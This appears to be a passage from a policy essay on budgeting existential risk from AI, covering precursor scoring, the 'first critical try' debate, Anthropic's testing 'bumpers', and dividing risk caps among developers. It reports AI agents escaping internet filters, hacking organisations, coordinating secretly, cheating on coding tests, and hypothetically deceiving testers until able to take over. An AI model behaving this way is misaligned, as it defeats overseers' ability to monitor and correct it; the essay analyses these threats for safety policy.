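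To apply the precursor rule, experts have to estimate what else would have had to go wrong:

| Step | Optimistic experts | Pessimistic experts |
|---|---|---|
| The agents gain a lasting foothold outside OpenAI's control | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| People fail to find and remove them | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| The agents then cause an existential catastrophe | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Charge | 1 in a million | 500 in a million |

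If we treat the risk without the attack as zero for simplicity, the optimists would charge 1% of the year's allowance and the pessimists would charge 500%. The result would therefore depend mostly on which experts the regulator chose.

The precursor rule is still the most useful of the three because it shows where the experts disagree, which in this case is mostly about whether people could find and remove the agents. Companies could learn something about that by hiding harmless agents in their own systems and measuring how long their security teams take to find them, an exercise the other two rules give nobody a reason to run.

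Under the NRC's approach, analysts would also examine the monitoring. If OpenAI's monitoring had been too weak to catch such an attack for three months beforehand, they would score the weakness over all three months, including the weeks when no agent attacked anyone. They would count it from the day it began, not the day someone discovered it, because discovering a flaw may raise everyone's estimate of the risk but doesn't raise the risk itself. If discovering flaws used up a company's budget, the company would have a reason not to look for them.

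### When a disaster serves as a warning

Read literally, the precursor rule could give a company a large credit for causing a deadly accident. Suppose an AI accident kills 10,000 people. The confusion that follows raises the chance of existential catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, but the accident also frightens governments into passing strict safety laws, which reduce the remaining risk for the century from 2% to 1%. The company would then be credited with lowering existential risk by 0.99 percentage points overall.

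Disasters sometimes lead to safer technology. Sattison reports that the estimated frequency of severe core damage in the United States was 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor per year for 1969–1979, and 1.6 in 10,000 for 1980–1981. Plants had to make many changes after Three Mile Island, and he attributes the lower risk partly to more reliable systems and additional protection. But he warns against inferring long-term trends from the programme's reports, because its methods and models changed so much. He also thinks the urgency after the accident made the programme focus too narrowly on whether another Three Mile Island was about to happen.

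Warnings may also lose their effect. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports Ord's view that COVID-19 produced a "newfound willingness to act" on extreme risks, but that the world would have to maintain this awareness. People may also respond to a disaster in harmful ways. A bioweapons attack could persuade countries to form the permanent, authoritarian world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example.

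Even if a warning works, the company shouldn't get credit for the accident. The safety laws reduced the risk, and governments could have passed the same laws without 10,000 deaths. The company also couldn't have known, when it took the risk, that governments would respond well. If accidents could earn credit, a company that had nearly used up its budget might benefit from causing one.

The regulator should still lower its forecast for the rest of the century to 1%, because the new laws have made people safer. But if it lets companies use the freed percentage point to release riskier systems, the total will return to 2% and people will be no safer than they were before the laws. The regulator can prevent this by lowering the cap along with the forecast.

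Near misses provide warnings with much less harm. At Davis-Besse, the NRC learned about a serious danger without any core damage. A regulator could encourage AI companies to report similar discoveries by reducing fines for self-reported flaws. It should still count the full risk against the budget, because the danger was the same whoever reported it.

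## Trial and error or anticipation

A near miss makes people safer only if they learn from it. Some writers on risk think people learn so much from small failures that a society that prevents all of them ends up in more danger. Others reply that people can't learn from a failure nobody survives. This dispute affects how many small AI failures a failure budget should allow for the sake of what people learn from them.

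### Wildavsky's case for small errors

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing harm, usually through central regulation. Resilience means trying things, making mistakes and learning to recover from them. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better. He objected to "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee that it is harmless.

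Wildavsky (1979) argued in *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, that when people try fewer things, they make fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors stay uncorrected. He also argued that nobody can list every possible accident, and that trying to rule them all out is so expensive that it leaves people less able to respond to one they didn't expect. He was sure the steam engine would have failed a test that required ruling out every accident.

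The agent fleet could benefit from small errors in this way. German invoices use a point where English ones use a comma, so an agent might read 1.500 euros as one and a half euros and underpay a supplier. The supplier complains, a clerk pays the rest, and engineers fix the fault. If the company had kept its agents away from invoices, the engineers might have discovered the fault only when an agent set the wrong chemical dose at a water plant.

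Wildavsky also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", which *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) discusses in a review of the book. Under this rule, a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. For example, an economy adapts partly because firms go bankrupt, so a government that rescues every large firm may weaken the whole economy.

He allowed exceptions. According to Short, he preferred anticipation when people could predict a change and knew what to do about it. If they lacked either kind of knowledge, he favoured more resilience, because preventive measures might do more harm than good. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and his letter recommended guarding against the most likely or most dangerous accidents. He also wanted variety, and said he would limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy supply.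 The same reasoning would count against letting thousands of organisations depend on one AI model.

Advanced AI puts these conditions in conflict. People can't predict how it will develop and don't know how to control it, which by Wildavsky's test is a reason to rely on resilience. But people might be unable to recover from some AI failures. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the world were so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would need to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

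The rule of sacrifice suggests how to settle the conflict, because it works only if failures don't spread from the parts to the whole. Wildavsky noted that backups help only as long as they fail independently of what they back up. An economy can learn from a firm's bankruptcy, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. His argument therefore supports tolerating AI failures that people can keep small, but not risking the failure of the whole.

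Short also found problems with the argument as it applies to ordinary risks. Wildavsky inferred that new technology must do more good than harm, because society keeps getting safer even as new hazards appear. Short replies that many of these hazards were old ones scientists had only just discovered, and that governments made people safer partly by monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation. He adds that Wildavsky counted total benefits and paid little attention to who bears the harm. This last objection applies to AI too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI learned from the error, but Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in.

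### A middle course

Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error can't work for existential risks, because people wouldn't be able to limit the damage and do better next time. He thought they had to foresee new threats and accept the cost of prevention. He was right that people can't learn from the catastrophe itself, but they can still learn something about how likely it is by studying near misses or experimenting with less dangerous versions of the same technology.

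Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse had already described such a strategy in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), a book about how the United States regulated dangerous technologies. Regulators start with strong precautions against the worst outcome. They then use tests and monitoring to find out how large the danger is, and relax or tighten the precautions as evidence comes in. In genetic engineering, one of the book's cases, early researchers used weakened bacteria in contained laboratories, and the US government loosened its rules once experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

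This approach lets people learn from errors, as Wildavsky wanted, while preventing the catastrophes that concerned Bostrom, provided that the containment holds. Containment is harder to guarantee for AI, because a capable system might work out that it is contained and wait for a better chance to escape, which a weakened bacterium can't do.

### The first critical try

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Many researchers worry that humanity has to solve it on the "first critical try", a phrase that Eliezer Yudkowsky used in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. The argument goes roughly like this:

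1. At some point someone will build AI that could kill or disempower everyone if it tried. This ability is a "decisive strategic advantage".
2. From then on, people's survival depends on what the AI chooses to do, because they can't stop it.
3. If it makes the wrong choice, nobody gets another try.
4. Nobody can safely test how an AI behaves when it has this advantage, because a fully realistic test would have to give it the advantage.
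5. Tests on weaker or confined systems are not a reliable guide to how it will behave.
6. People therefore have to get it right the first time, without a reliable test.

Christiano's low-stakes condition fails at the first step, since one decision could then destroy everything.

In a comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes "first" tries from "critical" ones. A try is critical if its failure would be unacceptable, and first to the extent that it differs in important ways from everything people tried before. The danger comes from tries that are both. If ten identical space capsules have already carried astronauts safely, the eleventh flight is critical for the people on board but hardly a first try. A new toaster design is a first try but not critical, because the engineers can build another if it doesn't work.

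### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) explains the idea with an ordinary example. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because water almost never does. With any existential risk, people can't learn from the final failure, so calling AI a critical try doesn't settle how dangerous it is.

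People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which engineers prepared for in settings where mistakes would do less harm. AI companies can similarly learn from failures that fall short of existential catastrophe, such as when they catch an AI trying to seize power. He thinks much of the worry is about the argument's fifth step, which concerns whether those failures happen in conditions similar enough to the dangerous ones.

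He also questions whether the first step has to come true, and distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage:

| Kind | What a takeover would require | How people might prevent AI from having this advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents work together | Rely less on AI agents to restrain each other, and stop them from coordinating |
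| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power at around the same time, without a shared plan | Hardest to prevent, because stopping communication isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Several agents seek power over a long period, without a shared plan | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over. But they may need other AI agents to do this. If only agents B, C and D can restrain agent A, all four together may be able to take over. People could reduce this danger by using AI tools that don't act as agents, or technologies that favour defenders.

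Agents might also seek power at the same time without coordinating in advance. A war could give many of them an opportunity at once, or one agent's rebellion could encourage others to join. If two agents escape six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second acts, but escapes a few days apart could overwhelm them.

These differences should affect how a regulator scores a near miss. An escaped agent that people catch within a week is a much more serious precursor if a hundred similar agents could have acted in that week.

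### Many correctable parts, one uncorrectable whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* on 4 May 2026, partly to answer people who say that companies will have many chances to correct AI. He mainly argues that people may be unable to retry a whole project even if they can retry many of its parts. A new shoe company can redesign its shoes several times, but it usually can't start again once it runs out of money. He calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that the whole is correctable because many of its parts are.

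Yudkowsky also discusses the Mars Observer probe, which illustrates the limits of testing better than the Viking lander does. NASA had experience with earlier probes, knew the physics and could test equipment on Earth, but it still lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel and oxidiser vapours probably leaked past a valve during its 11 months in space, then exploded when the engine restarted.

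Unlike a valve, an AI might deceive the people testing it. Yudkowsky's essay argues that an AI which knows it can't yet win may behave well until it can. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because a clever thief would return the ten dollars. A plan to have several superintelligent systems restrain each other also has to work the first time, because if the whole plan fails, nobody can try another one.

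Yudkowsky's warning that fixing the parts may not save the whole is almost the reverse of Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice, which says that failures in the parts help keep the whole stable. Either view can be right, depending on whether people learn what they need from the small failures before the large one.

Yudkowsky's historical examples don't show that a single try is hopeless. He uses France's Maginot Line, the border fortifications that German forces went around in 1940, as a case where a country prepared carefully and still failed on its only try. One commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and won. Another argued that the line had worked as intended by pushing the main battle into Belgium, where the French army then lost. Having only one try makes a hard problem much worse, but people still have to show that the problem is hard.

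### The best answers to Yudkowsky

Several people who commented on the essay already agreed that there will be a critical try, but disagreed about how much people can do beforehand. One commenter, evidently the AI safety researcher Sam Marks, argued that each new level of AI capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can substantially change that chance. Researchers can study how alignment fails, strengthen the world's defences and have the weaker systems do useful safety research. He complained that Yudkowsky often explains how such preparation could fail but rarely addresses the best reasons to expect it to help.

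Having weaker AI do the safety research is the most ambitious of these ideas. If it worked, people would face superintelligence with far more knowledge than they have now. But they would first have to trust the weaker AI, and another commenter worried that it may be easier for AI to make its successors more capable than to make them safe. In that case, companies would have to hold back capabilities while the safety work caught up.

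Kokotajlo suggests that people can make a try less of a first try by testing AI in very realistic conditions while preventing it from recognising the test. They can make it less critical by adding monitoring and backup defences, or by giving AI systems something to gain from cooperating. He is still pessimistic because he expects several critical tries as each generation of AI helps build the next. If two independent tries each have a one in three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 5 in 9. He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies race each other as they currently plan to, partly because few would pause for long while a rival caught up.

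A different answer is that alignment can fail without producing an AI that schemes to take over. A model that cheats on its tests or applies its training badly might do a lot of damage without trying to stop anyone from correcting it. This is a good reason to lower the estimated chance that a given failure is existential, but people could still become permanently disempowered through many small changes that no AI planned.

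An AI might have only one try as well, since people who caught it attempting a takeover would be better prepared afterwards. But if its first plan failed without anyone noticing, it could try another. A series of clumsy attempts that people did notice could even persuade them that such attempts are harmless.

### How much do the lessons carry over?

Much of the disagreement is about how far lessons from weaker AI apply to systems that could do irreversible harm. One commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* pointed out that people can learn a lot and still not learn enough.

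Suppose an AI design has 20 hidden flaws, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe once the system is powerful enough. Engineers fix every flaw that shows up in weaker systems. If each flaw has a chance q of staying hidden until the powerful system runs, the chance of catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − 0.1q)²⁰

| Chance that each flaw stays hidden | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 100% | 88% |
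| 50% | 64% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 1% |

Testing that catches 90% of the flaws would be extremely valuable, since it cuts the risk from 88% to 18%. But hardly anyone would board an aircraft with an 18% chance of crashing. People who emphasise the reduction and people who emphasise the remaining risk can sound as though they disagree about testing when they agree. They disagree about which row describes AI, which nobody has measured.

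Many lessons may carry over to new models, since companies often build them in much the same way as the old ones. An AI may also try to deceive people before it is good at it, as Marks pointed out in an earlier comment, so researchers could study deception while it is still easy to spot. But they might train away the clumsy deception and leave the skilful kind.

Gradual progress doesn't guarantee useful lessons. One commenter compared AI to a bomb that might set fire to the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, provides little reassurance if the danger begins only above some threshold. Anyone who relies on small steps therefore needs to explain how an early step would reveal a problem in a later one.

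John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that if people can see alignment problems and fix them by trial and error, they will probably do so, so most of the danger lies in cases where that process fails. It could fail because of a sudden jump in capability, an AI that hides its aims, an ordinary failure to notice a problem, or training that rewards a model for looking good to the people who grade it. This argument is helpful for choosing research topics, but we can't tell from it how common such cases are.

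### Bumpers and iterative deployment

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* makes one of the most explicit cases for trial and error in AI alignment. It compares safety tests to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. A company trains a model, then uses many different methods to look for signs of misalignment, including examining the model's internal workings and trying to provoke it into bad behaviour. If the company finds a warning sign, it looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. It keeps monitoring the model after release.

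The proposal assumes that some known method could detect a dangerously misaligned model before it does unrecoverable harm. Anthropic expects about half a dozen well-built methods to be enough for early systems roughly as capable as human experts. It gives a small example from Claude 3.7, in which tests found partly trained versions cheating on coding tasks, and changes to the training partly solved the problem.

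The essay is candid about its main weakness. If a company repeats the loop many times, the model that finally passes may simply be good at evading the tests. Suppose each of six tests misses 30% of misaligned models. If the misses are independent, about 1 misaligned model in 1,400 gets past all six. If models that fool one test tend to fool the others, it might be 1 in 20. The company retrains until a model passes, and aligned models always pass. The chance that the model it releases is misaligned then depends on how often training goes wrong:

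| Share of training attempts that produce a misaligned model | Chance that the released model is misaligned, with independent tests | The same, if 1 in 20 misaligned models passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07% | 5% |
| 99% | 7% | 83% |

In the worst case, the company rejects about 16 models on average before one passes. A long run of rejections should therefore make it less confident in the model that eventually passes. The odds improve if engineers fix the real cause each time, but get worse if they only remove the visible symptom.

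Anthropic also expects the approach to become less reliable as AI becomes much better than people at reasoning, especially about AI safety. Such a system might get around the tests in ways no human tester would think of. Anthropic hopes that companies will have trustworthy AI researchers to help them by then. The bumpers are therefore a plan for reaching the hardest stage with better tools, and they postpone the first critical try.

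OpenAI defends a related approach called iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it once imagined the arrival of AGI as a single moment but now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one in real use. Releasing models does expose problems that laboratories miss. But the view assumes that the series has no step where an important danger appears for the first time, and Yudkowsky disputes that assumption.

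### What happened in 2026

Events in 2026 tested the less ambitious part of these claims, which is that companies notice failures, stop and fix them. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped its external hacking tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

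More failures followed at OpenAI. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. Later that month, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

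Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, but the disclosure date doesn't show whether the incident happened before or after the fixes.

Supporters of trial and error can fairly say that nobody suffered an irreversible catastrophe, and that both companies gave up training time in response to what they found. In their best example, GPT-6.1 Astra, internal tests exposed a problem and the company held the model back, which is how bumpers should work.

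Their critics can fairly point out that OpenAI's agents got past their limits again within weeks of its first pause. The bumpers were also late to catch the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face discovered before OpenAI did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that the agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. Carlsmith suggests preventing agents from coordinating as one defence, and here it failed with agents that were far from superintelligent.

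The repeat failure is only moderate evidence that the first fixes didn't work. Suppose such escapes had averaged one a month, and the fixes were equally likely to have cut that rate by three quarters or to have done nothing. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, 23 days before the September escape. The chance of at least one escape in 23 days is about 17% if the fixes worked that well and 54% if they did nothing. One escape should therefore lower the probability that the fixes worked from 50% to about 25%. Better monitoring complicates this estimate, since it would reveal escapes that OpenAI might previously have missed.

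Neither side can use these events to show how an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would behave, because none of the systems had one. A model that openly exceeds its limits in a test is the easiest kind to catch. The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra might not have stopped a model that understood the test and waited until it was over to exceed its limits.

Companies could gather better evidence on how well lessons carry over from one model to the next. Before testing each new model, a company could write down which past failures its fixes should prevent and how often it expects each to recur, then publish the results. If the forecasts were accurate for several generations, people would have some reason to trust small steps. If new models kept failing in ways that earlier models gave no sign of, the company should stop treating its record of corrected errors as evidence that it can correct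 the next one.

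## Dividing and enforcing a budget for irreversible failures

Several AI companies could each cause the same irreversible catastrophe, so a cap on the total risk has little effect until a regulator sets each company's share. In the 1960s, aviation regulators similarly had to divide an acceptable accident rate for a whole aircraft into limits for its separate systems.

### How aviation arrived at 10⁻⁹

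An appendix to the FAA's guidance gives the history. British regulators worked out the limit in four steps, beginning with the supersonic airliner Concorde:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. They roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of these accidents, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ for all such faults together.
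3. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 system failures that could be catastrophic.
4. They divided 10⁻⁷ equally among the 100, which gave 10⁻⁹ each.

The last two steps came later, for convenience. The original Concorde standard limited only the total, but regulators found it too laborious to analyse every hazard and add up the results. *AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance, calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failures, each could meet its limit while the total was ten times the allowed level.

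The FAA keeps these numbers because aircraft designed using them, fail-safe principles and engineering judgement have proved acceptably safe in service. It doesn't treat them as targets for the accident rate. Decades of flying have tested the rough guess of 100, but nobody could test a similar guess about extinction that way.

Aviation's limit is also a rate per flight hour, so the number of accidents it permits grows with air traffic. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, airlines can expect one catastrophic systems failure a year if they fly 10 million hours in total, and ten if they fly 100 million. Extinction can happen only once and would kill everyone, so the cap on its risk has to cover all developers together, however many there are.

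### How much risk of extinction is tolerable?

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a number for that cap. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his December 2025 testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. He argued that the risk should be no higher than the background risk from asteroids and similar threats, and that people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year".

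He reached a similar figure by comparison with nuclear power in an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. He argued that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a meltdown, they should accept a chance of extinction between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. A newspaper column by Koch attributes to him a meltdown figure of 1 in a million, but still an extinction figure of 1 in 100 million. The extinction figure therefore comes from a judgement about how much worse extinction is than a meltdown, not from a fixed rule.

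Someone could object that the limit is too lax, because Russell would require extinction to be only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, though it would kill vastly more people. Extending HSE's line for industrial accidents to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of about 10⁻¹² a year, which is 10,000 times stricter than 1 in 100 million.

The limit could also be too strict, because AI, unlike asteroids, might prevent other disasters. Ord estimates the total natural existential risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in a million per year. An AI system that eliminated this risk but added a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of extinction would exceed Russell's limit tenfold and still leave humanity safer. This is a good reason to allow exceptions in principle, but a developer who claimed one would have to show how much risk the system removes and how much it adds.

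Russell told Whitworth that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. He seems to be comparing his yearly limit with AI executives' estimates, such as 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai and 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Whitworth doesn't say what period these estimates cover, and Amodei's is for catastrophic harm, which doesn't necessarily mean extinction. If both were estimates of extinction risk spread evenly over 50 years, the risk would be about 0.2% to 0.6% a year, or 200,000 to 600,000 times the limit. Russell says the true risk is very hard to estimate because nobody understands how these systems work.

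### Sharing out the total

Suppose governments adopt a cap of 1 in 100 million a year, which is 10 in a billion. Five developers each run two models, and each model could cause extinction through ten types of failure. Equal shares would be:

| Level | Number of shares | Yearly limit for each |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5 | 2 in a billion |
| Model | 10 | 1 in a billion |
| Type of failure in one model | 100 | 0.1 in a billion |

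The company with the agent fleet has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, which would be 50,000 times its share. It also couldn't prove by testing that it had reduced its risk to that share, because by the 3/n rule for clean tests, the fleet would have to run for about 1.5 billion years without a catastrophe.

Giving a sixth developer 2 in a billion as well would raise the total from 10 to 12. Dividing the 10 among all six would require the first five to cut their risk by a sixth, perhaps by withdrawing models that customers already use. The regulator could avoid this by giving the first five only 1.2 each at the start and holding 4 in reserve, enough for three more developers at 1.2.

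A newcomer might instead buy part of another developer's share. Trading works for pollution permits because inspectors can measure emissions, but nobody can measure a developer's extinction risk. Suppose a developer claims that its risk is only 0.5 in a billion and sells the other 1.5. If its true risk is 2, the developer profits from an optimistic estimate while the industry's total rises to 11.5 in a billion.

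A developer that exceeds its share is harder to deal with. If one developer runs a risk of 6 in a billion, the other four can keep the total at 10 by halving theirs, but this penalizes careful companies for another's carelessness. If it runs a risk of 1,000 in a billion (1 in a million), the other four couldn't make up for it even by closing down. One year at that level would use up the whole industry's budget for a century.

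The regulator therefore needs the power to stop an overspending developer immediately. A national regulator may not have that power over a foreign company. Russell says the head of one AI company told him that no company can leave the race on its own and that only government regulation could end it. If budget shares applied to only some competitors, the others would be free to race ahead.

### When failures share a cause

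If any one of several failures would be enough to cause extinction, the chance of at least one is never greater than the sum of their separate chances:

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

This is true however the failures are related. If all 100 types of failure in the table had the same cause and always happened together, the total risk would be 0.1 in a billion instead of 10. A regulator who adds up the shares is therefore being cautious.

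Shared causes are much more dangerous when a developer relies on several safeguards, because the developer will be tempted to multiply their failure rates. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a common cause defeats all three one time in 1,000, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, even though that cause accounts for only a tenth of each safeguard's failures. If the safeguards always fail together, the rate is 1 in 100, and the second and third add no protection.

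Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether alignment methods are likely to fail together. They compared seven methods with seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies already train models. In one, people rate a model's answers. In another, an AI rates them, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai conclude that five conditions could defeat all three:

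- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn to deceive early in training.
- Narrow training, such as on writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Judging a task is not much easier than doing it.
- Models apply their alignment training in dangerous ways in new situations.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only the last condition on the list threatens both. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, while in representation engineering, researchers alter how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. However, Dung and Mai know of no leading general-purpose model that uses debate.

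They call their analysis exploratory, and it lists conditions without estimating how likely each one is, so it can't be used to calculate a combined failure rate. It also leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which might catch what training misses. It still gives a strong reason not to multiply the failure rates of similar methods. Suppose one layer fails 1% of the time. Adding a second layer that also fails 1% of the time, but always in the same cases, leaves the combined rate at 1%, while adding one that fails independently 10% of the time cuts it to 0.1%.

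Aircraft manufacturers have to look directly for shared causes of failure. The FAA's guidance describes checks for equipment installed close together, for outside events such as fires and bird strikes, and for common errors in design or maintenance. Two AI monitors might similarly fail together because they run on the same server, were compromised by the same attacker or were trained on the same flawed data.

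The FAA also has a rule for hidden faults. If two failures together would be catastrophic and one could go unnoticed for more than one flight, the manufacturer has to assume that the hidden one has already happened. The chance of the other should then be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to show how safe a model would be if its monitoring had already failed.

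### Adding up the risks of one system's parts

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a way to divide the risk budget of a single AI system among its parts:

total risk ≈ data risk + hardware risk + model risk

Each part of the system has its own limit. Monitoring software predicts how the system will behave, and when a prediction is wrong, it identifies the part that is probably responsible. The software can then restrict the system's data, computing power or models.

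Banerjee and Raju treat the sum of the three risks as a practical way to allocate the total, and they assign any interactions to one part or another. They don't claim that the risks are independent. This approach is reasonable if someone already knows the total, but assessing the parts separately can miss risks that arise only when the parts combine.

The budget needs a separate entry for dangerous combinations. Suppose a model has a flaw that is dangerous only with enormous computing power. The yearly chance of extinction is 8 in a billion if both are present and zero if either is missing. An engineer who assessed the model and the hardware separately might record zero risk for each. One who knew about the combination might assign 4 in a billion to each, but fixing either would remove the full 8 in a billion. Risks that span several developers need a separate entry too, because their agents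 might be easy to contain one company at a time but not all at once.

Banerjee and Raju also define risk as the average harm over all outcomes, which has the drawback of combining extinction and minor faults in a single measure.

The monitoring would also give no warning of an AI system that behaved normally until it could take over, because nothing it did beforehand would be surprising. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that nobody can observe the component risks directly, and their guarantees depend on accurate estimates of when a risk will exceed its limit. A company can check such estimates against common failures, so the method looks much more promising for those than for extinction.

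### Enforcing a budget before anything goes wrong

A regulator has to enforce an extinction budget using things it can check in advance. It can't do so by watching companies use the budget up, because a reckless developer's record would almost certainly look as clean as a careful one's until the disaster. Fines and lawsuits wouldn't help, since no one would be alive to collect them.

Developers could be required to estimate a model's risk before releasing it. Koch reports that Russell wants developers to have to prove that the risk of losing control is below a set limit. But when the calculated risk is very small, the chance of a mistake in the analysis can matter more than the result. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 2 in a billion, equal to its share of the budget, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis missed something and the true risk is 1 in 10,000. That possibility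 alone adds 100 in a billion, or 50 times the developer's share.

Developers could also manipulate the estimates by hiring optimistic experts, or by splitting one type of failure into five so that each part falls below the limit. The regulator can reduce both problems by choosing the experts and defining the types of failure itself.

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why its system should be safe enough for a particular use and gives evidence for each step, so the regulator has more to examine than a number. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise researchers working on safety cases for advanced AI for focusing too much on release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced its hazards throughout development, and that passing its final tests is only part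 of the evidence. An AI developer who starts the safety case after training may be able to say only that tests found nothing wrong.

Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving what a company already wanted to do. One defence is to have someone other than the safety case's writers produce a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object to this because Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and because the people who came up with the idea meant risk cases to replace safety cases. An opposing case still seems worthwhile for AI, because the people writing the safety case often want to release the model.

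Limits on precursors are based on events that people can observe. A regulator might suspend a developer's licence after three serious escapes by its agents in a year, or after one that scores highly enough as a near miss. But a developer could stay within the limit by monitoring its agents less carefully. If it has four escapes a year and its monitoring catches half of them, it will report two. Even honest reports would give no warning of an AI system that made no attempt until it had a good chance of succeeding.

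British safety law also requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must take a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This rule gives developers a reason to keep reducing risk after they have met their limit, and they need to estimate only how much a measure would reduce the risk. British safety figures imply a value of £13 quadrillion for 8 billion lives, so reducing the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in a billion is worth £13 million a year. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, a developer would have to spend up to £130 million a year on that reduction.

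However, a developer who wanted to avoid the expense could argue that the measure would reduce the risk by only 1 in a trillion, so it would have to spend no more than £130,000. It might also claim that it had taken every practicable measure except not building the system. Dung and Mai give the extreme example of stopping AI development at its 2010 level. Nobody could have caused a catastrophe with AI at that level, but stopping there would have meant giving up so much that many developers would have carried on. The rule therefore also needs an upper limit on risk, so that a developer who can't make a system safe enough isn't allowed to build it.

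Russell would prefer to block unsafe systems with AI chips that check whether software is safe to run, though Whitworth notes that building them will be a challenge. Such chips might stop an unlicensed model before it did any harm, even if its developer ignored the regulator. But if the chips only checked for a licence, they wouldn't stop a model that the regulator had licensed because of a bad estimate.

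## Severity thresholds and risk tolerances in company policies and laws

To enforce an existential risk budget, a regulator would need a number for how much risk is acceptable. AI companies and lawmakers have mostly set only severity thresholds, which define how much harm makes an outcome catastrophic. A risk tolerance also limits the probability of that harm. For example, a policy might set a severity threshold by defining a catastrophe as an accident that kills 1,000 people. To set a risk tolerance, it would also have to limit the chance of such an accident, say to 1 in 10,000 a year.

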